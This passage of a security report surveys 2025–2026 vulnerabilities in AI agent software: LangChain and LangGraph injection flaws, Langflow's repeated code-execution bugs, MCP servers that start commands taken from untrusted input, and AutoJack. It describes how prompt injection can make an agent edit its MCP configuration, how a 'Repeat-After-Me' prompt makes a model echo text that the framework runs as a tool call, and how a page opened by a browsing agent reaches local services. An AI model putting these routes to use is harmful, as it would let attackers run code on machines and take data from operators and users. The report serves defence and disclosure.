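Porat's report also led to an advisory for LangChain's JavaScript version on the same day. In CVE-2025-68665, which OSV scores at 8.6, the saving method `toJSON()` failed to escape the same `lc` key. The advisory, in GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025), explains that the loader could build only classes in lists supplied by the framework or the developer. Secrets were less well protected, because the setting for reading environment variables had no explicit default and in practice behaved as if it were on.

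The patch added escaping and turned off the lookup. A missing secret now causes an error instead of an empty value, so developers who relied on the old behaviour will notice immediately. The JavaScript core package is fixed in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8.

Two codebases in different languages omitted the same escaping step, which suggests that the format was more to blame than one programmer's oversight. A format that mixes trusted objects with arbitrary data and uses an ordinary key to tell them apart is safe only if everyone who writes a saving function remembers to escape that key.

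### Files and conversations: the March 2026 disclosures

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, presented three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph as three paths to a company's data. Two of them, CVE-2025-68664 and CVE-2025-67644, had been public since December, and only CVE-2026-34070 was new. The December advisory for CVE-2025-68664 credits Porat with finding the escaping flaw, and Tokarev and another researcher with findings that led to the stricter defaults.

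CVE-2026-34070, with a score of 7.5, is a path traversal flaw. LangChain can load a prompt from a configuration that gives the location of another file, such as a list of sample answers, and the loading code accepted any location. If a platform let users share prompt configurations, an attacker could publish one that pointed to a password file on the server, and LangChain would insert that file's contents into the prompt. The code read only text, JSON and YAML files, but JSON and YAML are common formats for cloud credentials. Tokarev calls the functions public and documented, while LangChain describes them as undocumented and outdated in its advisory, in OSV's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026). Version 1.2.22 rejects absolute paths and paths that climb out of a folder, and LangChain plans to remove the functions in version 2.0.0.

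CVE-2025-67644, with a score of 7.3, is an SQL injection flaw in LangGraph, which developers use to build multi-step agents. LangGraph saves an agent's state in checkpoints, which one version stores in a SQLite database. A program can search the checkpoints with a filter such as "user is Maria". LangGraph correctly passed the value, "Maria", as a query parameter, but it inserted the field name, "user", directly into the SQL. Someone who could choose the field name could rewrite the condition and read everyone's checkpoints, including their conversations. Version 3.0.1 of the SQLite checkpoint package checks field names.

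The advisories describe much narrower conditions for the three flaws than Cyera did when it said, in a description repeated by The Hacker News, that they could drain data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment". The file flaw requires an application that accepts prompt configurations from outsiders. The SQL flaw affects custom servers that use SQLite and let outsiders choose field names, according to OSV's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025). LangChain argues there that such users would often have legitimate access to the whole database. That argument does not apply to a company that relies on the filter to keep one employee from reading another's conversations with an HR assistant.

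### Whether the flaws share a cause

No single repair would have prevented all three flaws, because their immediate causes differ. Fixing one required escaping, another a check on file paths, and the third a check on field names. Injected model output is the usual route only for the serialization flaw, while the other two require only an application that accepts the wrong kind of input.

The flaws are also loosely alike, because in each case the developers assumed that only programmers would write a certain part of the input: the marker on a saved object, the location of a file or the name of a database field. The SQL flaw is the clearest example, because LangGraph protected the value but not the field name beside it. The assumption was reasonable while programmers wrote those parts, but it failed once applications began to take them from users, shared prompts and models.

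According to Cyera's timeline, LangChain received all three reports on the same day, December 3, 2025, after an audit of these products. Their appearing together is weak evidence of anything peculiar to LangChain, because a similar audit of another framework might have produced a similar list.

Later flaws are better evidence of a lasting problem. Besides the May flaw in LangChain Core, OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* describes a flaw in the client software for LangSmith, LangChain's companion service. The client restored publicly shared prompts from the service without distinguishing them from a company's own. In June 2026, OSV's *LangChain* (2026) reported that several file-handling components still failed to keep paths inside their intended folder. Both unsafe loading and unchecked paths reappeared within months of a repair, in code the original fixes had not covered.

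## Langflow: repeated flaws in a product that runs users' code

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents in a web browser. Users connect blocks on a canvas, such as a prompt, a model and a database search, into a "flow", which the Langflow server runs. The blocks are built from Python code that users can edit. Langflow is designed to run its users' code, unlike Semantic Kernel, which ran text from outside sources as code by mistake. Langflow's security therefore depends on who can use it and what their code can access.

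In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a report for the security company Horizon3, Sunkavally (2025) calls this "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone who can log in. Langflow is also designed without a sandbox, so the code runs with the server's permissions and can read any passwords and API keys the server holds. Sunkavally considers four CVEs from 2024 questionable because they seem to assume that the attacker already has an account or that the server has no login.

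### A validator that ran what it checked

Sunkavally looked for something an attacker could do without an account and found suspicious source code within minutes. Langflow checks users' Python for errors at an endpoint, a web address where a server accepts one kind of request. Before version 1.3.0, this endpoint accepted requests from anyone.

1. It parsed the submitted code and picked out the import statements and function definitions.
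2. It imported each module named in the code, to see whether the module existed.
3. It compiled each function definition and ran it with `exec()`, a relative of the `eval()` behind Semantic Kernel's hotel search flaw.

The third step is dangerous because a function definition can contain code that Python runs immediately. Running a definition makes the function available without running the instructions inside it, but Python does evaluate any default arguments and decorators. In `def book(day=today()):`, `today()` is a default argument, which supplies the value of `day` if the caller doesn't. Python calls `today()` when it runs the definition, even if nothing ever calls `book`. A decorator is a line beginning with @ that sits above a definition and usually wraps the function in another one, such as a login check. Both places accept any expression, including one that starts a program on the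 server. The endpoint also returned error messages to the caller, so an attacker could deliberately cause an error that contained stolen data and read it in the response.

Horizon3 reported the flaw on February 22, 2025. Langflow's developers merged a repair 11 days later and released it in version 1.3.0 on March 31. CVE-2025-3248 became public on April 7 with a CVSS score of 9.8, and somebody published a working exploit two days later.

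The fix required callers to log in, but the endpoint still ran their code. Sunkavally noted that a logged-in user could still use it to gain superuser rights, which give full administrative control, but that logged-in users already had other ways to do this in Langflow.

### Automatic login

The new login requirement did little to protect servers with default settings. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that a setting called `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN`, on by default, logged in every visitor to the visual editor as a superuser without a password. Later versions required a key for requests from other programs. But another endpoint gave any caller a superuser token, which works in place of a password and was valid for 365 days. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed this flaw in July 2026 as CVE-2026-9103. It warned that malicious websites might also be able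 to steal the tokens from visitors' browsers.

Automatic login is convenient for someone trying Langflow on their own laptop but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. Sunkavally believed in 2025 that most internet-facing servers had it turned off, but gave no figures.

By default, Langflow created a superuser account with a standard name and password, which it was supposed to remove when the operator disabled automatic login. According to Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, the removal failed if anyone had already used automatic login, so a server that looked secure still accepted the standard password. IBM fixed this in version 1.10.2.

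### A public endpoint that accepted a stranger's flow

The next major flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in an endpoint that was public on purpose, so requiring a login could not have fixed it. The endpoint lets visitors run a flow that its owner has published, such as a customer service chatbot. Normally the visitor's request identifies the flow, and the server fetches that flow from its database.

The request could also include an optional `data` parameter containing a complete flow. If it did, the server ran the caller's flow instead of the stored one and passed the Python in its blocks to `exec()` (GCVE, 2026). The fix removed the parameter, so visitors can run the owner's flow but can't substitute their own.

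*CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the security company Sysdig, shows how quickly attackers reacted to the advisory. Sysdig set up vulnerable decoy servers within hours of its publication and recorded the traffic they received over the next two days.

| Time after the advisory | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | GitHub publishes the advisory on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC |
| 19 hours 59 minutes | A scanner runs a harmless command to test whether the attack works |
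| 21 to 24 hours | Attackers with their own scripts list files and try to install a second program |
| 24 hours 50 minutes | An attacker starts copying environment variables, including any keys and passwords in them |

The attacks came from six internet addresses but probably from fewer people, since four addresses sent identical requests and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. Sysdig's figure of 20 hours is the time until an attack reached one of its decoys, so real servers may have been attacked sooner. The stolen keys it reported also came from decoys, but CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on March 25.

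Sysdig found no demonstration code on GitHub when the attacks began, but the attackers hardly needed any, because the advisory named the endpoint and described how to insert code. Advisories have to include such detail so that operators can judge their own risk.

Operators may have had no repaired version to install at that point. The CVE record lists 1.9.0 as the first safe version, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that version's release to April 14, four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies. The NVD lists version 1.8.2 as safe, and that version may have come out earlier. Sysdig emphasises detecting attacks as they happen, which is what its product does, but it also advises operators to block access to the endpoint, which would have protected them without a new version.

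### The validator again

Meanwhile the validator was still running function definitions. The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting vulnerabilities, reported this to Langflow in July 2025 and asked for updates in September and October. In January 2026 it published the flaw, with no fix available, in *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). It said the only useful protection was to restrict access to the product.

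This flaw, CVE-2026-0768, affected versions up to 1.4.2 and could be exploited without logging in, even though version 1.3.0 had added a login requirement. The most likely explanation is automatic login. Attacks exploiting the flaw first appeared in late August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. Within days, the security company VulnCheck recorded more than 360 attempts against its decoys in Britain.

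Two more CVEs cover flaws in the same validator. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* describes CVE-2026-0770, which attackers had been using since June 27. CVE-2026-8481, published in July, covers attackers who have an account. The 2025 repair had accepted that logged-in users could run code through the validator. A year later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gave that flaw a critical score of 9.9.

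Since version 1.10.1, the validator compiles each function definition, which still reveals syntax errors, but no longer runs it. SonicWall notes that the fix did not change the functions that run users' blocks. The validator therefore lost almost nothing useful, and the developers could have made the same change in 2025.

### Ways around a ban on custom code

Operators who don't want users to run their own Python can turn off a setting called `allow_custom_components`. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* disclosed three flaws in Langflow's restrictions on running code:

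- A built-in block that runs Python did not check the setting. A filter should have stopped users from supplying code to the block, but it looked only for a field named exactly "code".
- A piece of text describing a field's data type reached `eval()` inside Pydantic, a library for checking data.
- A feature that lets other agents call a flow skipped a check that other public endpoints applied. An attacker needed no account if the operator had enabled the feature and published an agent without a login.

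The first two flaws required an account. IBM offered no workaround and advised upgrading to version 1.11.2.

The public endpoint from March had a similar problem. Its blocklist was meant to cover blocks that could run code, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) names three agent blocks that it omitted. Semantic Kernel's blocklist failed in the same way.

An attacker can exploit most Langflow flaws without involving a language model. Flaws in the Agentic Assistant, which uses a model to write new blocks, are an exception. In CVE-2026-33873, Langflow ran the model's code as part of validating it, so anyone who could influence the model's output might run code on the server. The advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation*, recommends checking the code without running it or, if Langflow must run it, requiring approval first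 and using a sandbox separate from the server. A flaw disclosed in October again let users make the assistant produce blocks that ran commands on the server.

### Version 1.13.0

On October 28, IBM disclosed two more flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, each with a severity score of 9.8. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that they affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM's bulletin describes one flaw as an incomplete fix to an earlier control on automatic login, and another as reachable through MCP, the protocol for offering tools to agents.

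Version 1.13.0, released six days before the bulletin, fixed both flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, an update to the older series released the same day, did not include the fixes, so operators who installed it remained exposed. IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off had been vulnerable. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used attack-testing tool, uses CVE-2026-93680 to list a server's tools but does not run code.

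Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes a flaw, published on December 3, that lets a logged-in user reach data they should not have access to. The flaw arose because Langflow mixed up storage belonging to users with storage belonging to flows. Version 1.13.1 fixes it, so anyone who installed 1.13.0 needs to upgrade again.

### What attackers used, and how soon

| Date | Flaw | Route to code execution | Repair | Known attacks |
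|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | The validator runs parts of function definitions | Login required (1.3.0) | KEV, May 5, 2025 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-0768 | The same validator | None at publication; execution removed in 1.10.1 | From late August 2026 |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 | A public endpoint runs the caller's flow | Parameter removed (1.9.0, or 1.8.2 in the NVD) | Within 20 hours; KEV, March 25 |
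| June 2026 (first attacks) | CVE-2026-0770 | The same validator | Code compiled but never run (1.10.1) | From June 27; KEV, July 21 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-9103 and CVE-2026-8481, together CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login, then the same validator | 1.10.1 | KEV, August 4 |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-19286 | Calls from other agents skip a check | 1.11.2 | Not in KEV by October 30 |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | A login bypass; code execution without an account | 1.13.0, with automatic login off by default | Not in KEV by October 30 |

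As of October 30, 2026, the KEV catalogue listed six Langflow flaws. VulnCheck, which uses its own evidence, had counted 12 exploited flaws by about the start of September, 11 of them first exploited in 2026. Neither number is a count of separate mistakes. At least three of the six KEV entries (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-9198) involve the same validator.

The time from disclosure to the first observed attack ranges from 20 hours for CVE-2026-33017 to more than seven months for CVE-2026-0768. The longer figure is probably misleading. Attacks on CVE-2026-0768 target the same endpoint as attacks on CVE-2025-3248, which had begun by May 2025, so attackers may have been exploiting the weakness all along, with their attacks recorded under the older CVE number.

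Attackers also still use old flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collects social media posts from November 2026 about attacks that used the original validator flaw, 19 months after its repair. The 20-hour figure is a reason for operators to keep Langflow off the open internet, since few organisations can install every update within a day.

### Access control or isolation

One reading of this history is that users need to run code, so Langflow should focus on controlling who is a user. The login added in 1.3.0 and the new default in 1.13.0 both follow this reasoning. This approach works for one person on a laptop, or for a small team whose members would trust each other with the server's passwords.

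Because Langflow runs users' code, any failure of access control can become remote code execution. CrowdSec reported on CVE-2026-33497, a path traversal flaw in the endpoint that serves profile pictures. It let anyone read files on the server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. An attacker with the key could presumably forge a superuser's login and then run code through the ordinary editor. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 IP addresses in the second half of August 2026.

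The other reading is that only isolation will end the series of flaws, with Langflow running users' code in a sandbox away from the server's own process and secrets. The August flaws are the best evidence for this, because users had at least two unrelated ways around a setting meant to let operators block custom code. IBM's severity scores also support isolation. If it is a critical flaw for a logged-in user to run commands on the server, Langflow needs a barrier between the server and users who have already logged in.

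The repairs to the public endpoint and the validator do not settle the question, because Langflow did not need to run code in either place and the developers could simply stop it from doing so. A product that must run users' code can still run it in fewer places.

Sandboxing users' code seems necessary for any server whose users should not all have full control of it, but it would not prevent every flaw. A flow that calls a paid model needs that model's key, so malicious code inside the sandbox might still steal or misuse it. Sandboxing also would not have prevented the storage mix-up disclosed in December. But it would reduce many complete server takeovers to the loss of one flow's data and keys.

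None of the fixes described here adds a sandbox. Until Langflow has one, operators can limit the damage through how they deploy it. Sunkavally recommends putting an exposed server in an isolated network, behind a company-wide login, or both. Running a separate server for each team, with only the keys that team needs, would also keep one compromised account from exposing other teams' keys.

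## Model Context Protocol: tool servers and local services that accept any caller

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer writes a tool once, as a separate program, and any agent that follows the protocol can use it. This puts another program, often written by a stranger, between the model's tool call and the operation it requests. Many flaws in MCP software come from accepting requests from any caller or trusting whatever the caller sends.

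### From tool list to tool call

The server is the program that offers tools, and the client is the agent's side of the connection. Suppose the refund agent tracks parcels through a courier's MCP server.

1. The client requests the server's list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. It has a name, such as `track_parcel`, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. This tool takes one piece of text, the parcel number.
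3. The framework puts the definitions into the model's context.
4. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and a parcel number.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.

The schema constrains only the form of the call. The server can use it to check that the input is text, but not that the text is a real parcel number or that it came from someone entitled to ask.

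The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines two standard ways for a client to connect to a server. With stdio, which is local, the client starts the server by running a command, and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and the client sends each message as a web request. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that MCP's designers originally had the local arrangement in mind, with a single AI application talking to a program on the same machine. A login adds little there because the only caller is the application that started the server, whereas a network server can have many callers, including strangers.

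### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. Local servers should take any credentials from their environment rather than use the protocol's login procedure. For network servers, the specification separates what developers must do from what they should do. The first three rules in this table come from the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026).

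| Measure for a network server | Status |
|---|---|
| Check the Origin header of every connection | Required |
| When running on a user's own machine, accept connections only from that machine | Recommended |
| Authenticate every connection | Recommended |
| Use the protocol's login procedure, based on the OAuth standard | Recommended if the server supports authorization |
| Accept only access tokens issued for this server | Required if the server supports authorization |

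Browsers use the Origin header to identify the website a request came from. Checking it prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address that a website's name points to so that a visitor's browser treats a service on the visitor's own machine as part of that website.

A developer can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still publish a server that runs tools for anyone who can reach it, and some have. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of the public internet that confirmed about 640 active MCP servers. The researchers fully tested 414 of them and separately counted those that let callers use tools without credentials. They did not count a server merely for lacking OAuth, since it might have another kind of login.

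### A configuration value that becomes a command

In April 2026, the company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on how MCP clients connect to local servers. Anthropic supplies software kits for building these clients. To start a local server, a developer gives the kit a command and its arguments. For example, the command `python` with the argument `myapp.py` starts the server stored in that file.

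The kit runs whatever command it receives. If the command starts an MCP server, the kit returns a connection to it. Otherwise, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run, as OX Security explains in a technical companion to the report. This is harmless when the developer has written the command into the program, but it allows remote code execution when an application lets an outsider supply the command.

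OX Security came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let developers configure their own local MCP servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX then looked for the same pattern elsewhere, and its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the results into four groups.

- **Open settings pages.** LiteLLM, Agent Zero and other products let users add an MCP server by entering a command, which the product ran on its own host. Some required an account, but one of these, Bisheng, let anybody register. Langflow belongs here too, because its automatic login gave strangers access to the MCP settings.
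- **Incomplete allowlists.** Flowise and Upsonic accepted only certain programs. Some of those programs can start any other program if they receive the right arguments, so the restriction had little effect.
- **Injected prompts.** Windsurf, a coding tool, let its model edit the file that lists its MCP servers. Text from a malicious website could make the model add an entry, and Windsurf then ran the command in it.
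- **Hidden options.** The web pages of DocsGPT and Letta offered only network connections, but the servers behind them still accepted the local kind. An attacker could alter the request after leaving the page. OX ran commands on Letta's production servers in this way.

OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although in its demonstration the victim first visits the attacker's site and copies a prompt from it. The other coding tools OX examined asked the user to approve the file change at least once, and under those products' standards an approved change is not a vulnerability.

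OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures reflect how widely people use MCP more than how many systems an attacker could take over, since the downloads include programs with the command hard-coded, where no outsider can change it. The stronger evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms and obtained at least ten CVE numbers, several for products whose developers then released a fix.

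### Anthropic's reply and the question of responsibility

OX asked Anthropic to change the software kits. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the design, and said that starting local programs this way was a secure default and that developers were responsible for cleaning the input. Anthropic did not object to publication.

Several other organisations rejected OX's reports on similar grounds. Some said their product was meant to let users run code. Others said they supplied only the connection and that developers who used it were liable for their own applications. A third group relied on a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic.

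OX argues mainly from scale. It told SecurityWeek that MCP "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer", and it argues that one change in Anthropic's kits would protect every project built on them. Many teams made the same mistake independently, and OX lists five more products, including LibreChat and Cursor, in which other researchers had found it. This supports OX's case, because when so many competent developers misuse a function, its design is probably partly to blame.

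Anthropic's position is stronger on the function's purpose. A kit has to be able to start programs to offer local connections, because making a local connection means starting a program. Every common programming language has a similar function, which is not generally considered a vulnerability in the language.

OX's proposed remedies help show what the disagreement is about. A list of permitted program names would do little, as Flowise and Upsonic found. Letting users choose only from a list of complete commands would work, but a general-purpose kit can't supply that list because applications need different servers. Each application's developer would have to write it. OX also suggested a setting that developers must switch on before the kit accepts arbitrary commands. This wouldn't make an unsafe application safe, and some developers would copy the setting along with the rest of an example,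 but it would lead others to consider the risk.

The dangerous step happens before the client and server exchange any MCP messages, and connecting over a network doesn't involve it, so "protocol flaw" is the wrong name. The immediate mistake is in the application that accepted a command from an untrusted person. But safer defaults helped make SQL injection less common, which is a reason to change the development kits too. Anthropic could do that without accepting that its protocol is broken.

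Until then, OX's advice is sound whoever is to blame. Applications should let users choose only among commands the developer has approved in full, and operators should run MCP services in a sandbox and keep them off the public internet.

### 253 bugs in 118 servers

The OX cases concern how a client starts a server. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) tested what servers do with the arguments they receive and found 253 verified bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 open-source MCP servers.

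An attack called Repeat-After-Me supports the premise that a server should treat every argument as hostile. The attacker writes text in the format the agent framework uses for tool calls and asks the model to repeat it. The framework then treats the model's copy as a real call and runs it. The attack worked with six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

The test method is a form of fuzzing: sending a program large numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they would miss a file tool that opens a password file outside its permitted folder and reports success. ToFu instead checks each tool against its own description. If the description limits the tool to files "within the workspace", opening any other file counts as a violation. A language model reads the description, chooses suitable checks from a set of 74 and helps write the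 first test inputs. ToFu judges the outcome with fixed rules, not the model, comparing the input with the tool's response and, for Python servers, with the files, network connections and programs the tool used.

The researchers began with a public collection of 13,875 records and narrowed it as follows.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in the collection | 13,875 |
| On GitHub with at least ten stars, still maintained, duplicates and clients removed | 2,222 |
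| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Code still available and at least one tool found | 1,404 |
| Installed successfully and listed their tools | 482 |
| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Returned at least one successful result | 273 |

ToFu reported 508 possible bugs in the last group. The researchers reproduced them and read the code to learn what each server was meant to do, so that they would not count intended behavior, such as a script runner running a script, as a bug. They rejected 103 reports as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. The number of affected tools is higher than the number of bugs because one bug can affect several tools.

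| Weakness | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without neutralising it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Input can forge entries in the server's log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts an address it should refuse, such as an internal service |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep |
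| Command injection | 3 | Input runs as an operating-system command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file |

About two thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection. These are usually less serious than the others, because reflected text does harm mainly when another program displays it as a web page or otherwise acts on it. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying. Some servers damaged the test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another shut down terminal sessions it had not opened.

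The 118 servers are 43% of those tested, but that share is not an estimate for MCP servers in general. The sample leaves out unpopular projects, servers written in other programming languages and most servers that need an account with an outside service. Within the sample, many tools did not run far enough to reveal a flaw. Only one of the 123 tools on a server for the Sitecore publishing system succeeded, because the others could not log in. The study also tested tools one at a time, so it would miss a flaw that needs two calls in sequence.

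The fuzzer misses bugs. Three repeated runs each produced roughly 430 unverified reports, with totals differing by only about 2%, but just 342 reports appeared in all three. Running every check on every tool uncovered 13 real bugs that the normal method had missed. These 273 servers therefore probably contain more than 253 bugs. The researchers supplied the hostile arguments directly instead of getting a model to produce them, so the tests didn't measure how many of the bugs an outsider could exploit.

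### How other scans compare

Earlier researchers mostly searched code for known dangerous patterns. Ananto and colleagues place the 2025 study *MCP at First Glance* in this group and say that it applied both general and MCP-specific checks. *MCP-in-SoS* (March 2026) nevertheless states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically assessed code-level vulnerabilities in public MCP servers. This claim seems to overlook at least part of the 2025 work.

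Another approach is to collect flaws that people have already reported. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers this way. A search for "MCP" in the US vulnerability database in February 2026 returned 116 entries, but only 35 directly concerned open-source servers. The rest of the 53 came from the projects' own advisories and bug reports. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) has 24 validated cases, of which 14 were critical and seven were high severity.

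That proportion looks very different from the ToFu results, where routine bugs outnumber dramatic ones. The most likely reason is that people tend to report the worst flaws, while a fuzzer records everything its rules cover. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* warns that its cases depend on disclosure. It also suggests that MCP flaws may be unusually severe because servers often have privileged access to files and databases. Both explanations could be true, and 24 cases are too few to separate their effects.

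None of these studies gives the share of all MCP servers that are vulnerable. Automated analysers also give different results for the same servers. When Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on their 273 servers, the number flagged ranged from 46 to 119. The studies did find similar kinds of mistake, many of them familiar web application weaknesses such as unchecked paths, addresses and commands.

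### AutoJack: a web page on the inside

Developers often run a service on their own computer without a login and let it accept connections only through localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. This keeps outsiders from connecting directly, but the service is still exposed if an agent on the same computer browses the web. A page the agent opens may contain a script, which would run on that computer and could connect to the service.

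Microsoft demonstrated this in June 2026 with AutoGen Studio, its prototyping interface for agents, and called the attack AutoJack. It goes as follows.

1. A developer runs AutoGen Studio and, on the same machine, an agent that summarises web pages.
2. A user gives the agent the address of an attacker's page, or an injected prompt leads it there.
3. The agent's browser opens the page, and a script in the page contacts AutoGen Studio through localhost.
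4. AutoGen Studio checks that the request's Origin is the local machine, and accepts it.
5. AutoGen Studio does not ask for a login, even if the developer has turned logins on. The general login check skipped all MCP addresses because its developers expected the code behind those addresses to do its own check, and nobody had written one.
6. AutoGen Studio takes a command from the request and runs it to start a "local MCP server". This is the step OX Security criticised, and it launches whatever program the attacker named.

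Once the agent's browser has opened the page, the script carries out the rest of the attack without the model having to follow any instructions, so even a model that resisted every injected prompt would not have stopped it at that point.

Microsoft's explanation of the fourth step is incomplete. A browser normally puts the website's name in the Origin header, whether a person or an agent is using it, so a request from the attacker's site should fail the check. Microsoft says that anything a local agent loads inherits the machine's identity, and its demonstration did open the calculator on the developer's desktop. An agent that can run code could pass the check more easily, because a program other than a browser can set the header to any value. In either case, the header can't prove that a request came from the developer.

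AutoGen Studio's developers changed the software to store the command on the server under a random identifier, and a connection can now refer only to an identifier that already exists. They also made requests to the MCP addresses go through the normal login, which is the more general repair. The MCP specification requires network servers to check the Origin header but only recommends authentication. In this case, authentication would have stopped a request that passed the Origin check.

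The flaw affected only pre-release code that developers had built from source. For any agent that browses, Microsoft also recommends running the browser under a separate user account or in a container, so that a page it opens can't reach the developer's own services.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a similar flaw. Before version 1.0.216, it automatically started a local web service that would run callers' commands without requiring a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026). Any program on the machine could use the service. Any website the developer visited in an ordinary browser could use it too, because the service's settings allowed browsers to send it requests from other sites.

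### OpenCode: a client that trusts its server

A second OpenCode flaw could let a remote MCP server run its code on a developer's machine when the developer signed in to the server, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026).

When a developer signs in, the server supplies the web address of the login page, which OpenCode passed to a helper that opens the browser. On Windows and in its built-in Linux environment, the helper inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, Windows' command language. It didn't escape the address, so a crafted one could add the attacker's own instruction. On macOS and ordinary Linux, OpenCode opened the browser without a command shell, so the attack didn't work.

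The usual precaution, checking that the address begins with HTTP or HTTPS, would not have helped here because the attack used an ordinary HTTPS address. The fix was to update the helper, a widely used package called open. Someone reported its behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and its developers fixed the problem in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older version.

Pillar Security reported the flaw on August 29, 2026, and proposed a severity score of 9.8. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, released the fix on September 28 as a routine change. It published no advisory and requested no CVE, because its security policy places user-configured MCP servers "outside our trust boundary". Scanners that rely on CVE numbers will therefore not flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, so users have to check their version themselves.

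Anomaly's policy makes sense for local servers, because a developer who starts a malicious program has already let it run code, and the login page adds nothing to what it can do. That reasoning does not apply to remote servers. Connecting to one lets it supply text and tool results, which may be risky enough, but does not let it start programs on the developer's machine. The server may also have been safe when the developer added it and changed owners later.

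Anomaly's assumption conflicts with the protocol's own guidance. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes malicious servers that supply harmful addresses during sign-in and tells developers of hosted clients to guard against them. The addresses it describes make a client contact internal services. A nearly identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that relays MCP connections, had already received the number CVE-2025-6514 in July 2025.

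### The confused deputy

Microsoft calls the browsing agent in AutoJack a confused deputy, a program that uses its greater authority on a caller's behalf without checking whether the caller is entitled to it. The attacker's page could not reach AutoGen Studio from outside, but the agent's browser could reach it and delivered the page's request. The refund agent is also a confused deputy when an email from one customer leads it to use the shop's database account to look up another customer's order.

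MCP's security guidance describes a version that involves no language model at all. Some MCP servers act as a go-between for another company's service, such as online file storage. The storage company knows the go-between by a single fixed identity, even though many different clients connect through it. An attack on a user, here called Maria, works like this:

1. Maria connects her usual client and approves the go-between's access to her files. The storage company leaves a cookie in her browser to remember the approval.
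2. An attacker registers a new client with the go-between and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
4. Maria clicks it. The storage company finds the cookie, recognises the go-between and skips the approval screen.
5. The go-between sends a login code to the return address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can then use Maria's files through the go-between.

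Maria approved the go-between for her own client, but the cookie records only that she approved the go-between. To fix this, the go-between should ask the user to approve each new client on its own approval page before it contacts the storage company. That page has to name the client, list the access requested and show the return address. The go-between must also refuse any return address that differs from the registered one.

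The guidance also forbids a shortcut called token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. The MCP server might then be unable to tell its clients apart, and the other service's logs might show the wrong source for a request. Someone with a stolen token could also use the MCP server to extract data. A server that accepts only tokens issued for itself avoids this, but it still needs to check whether each caller may use a particular file, order or command, because a valid token only identifies the caller.

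## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Sentry: outside text and private data in one agent

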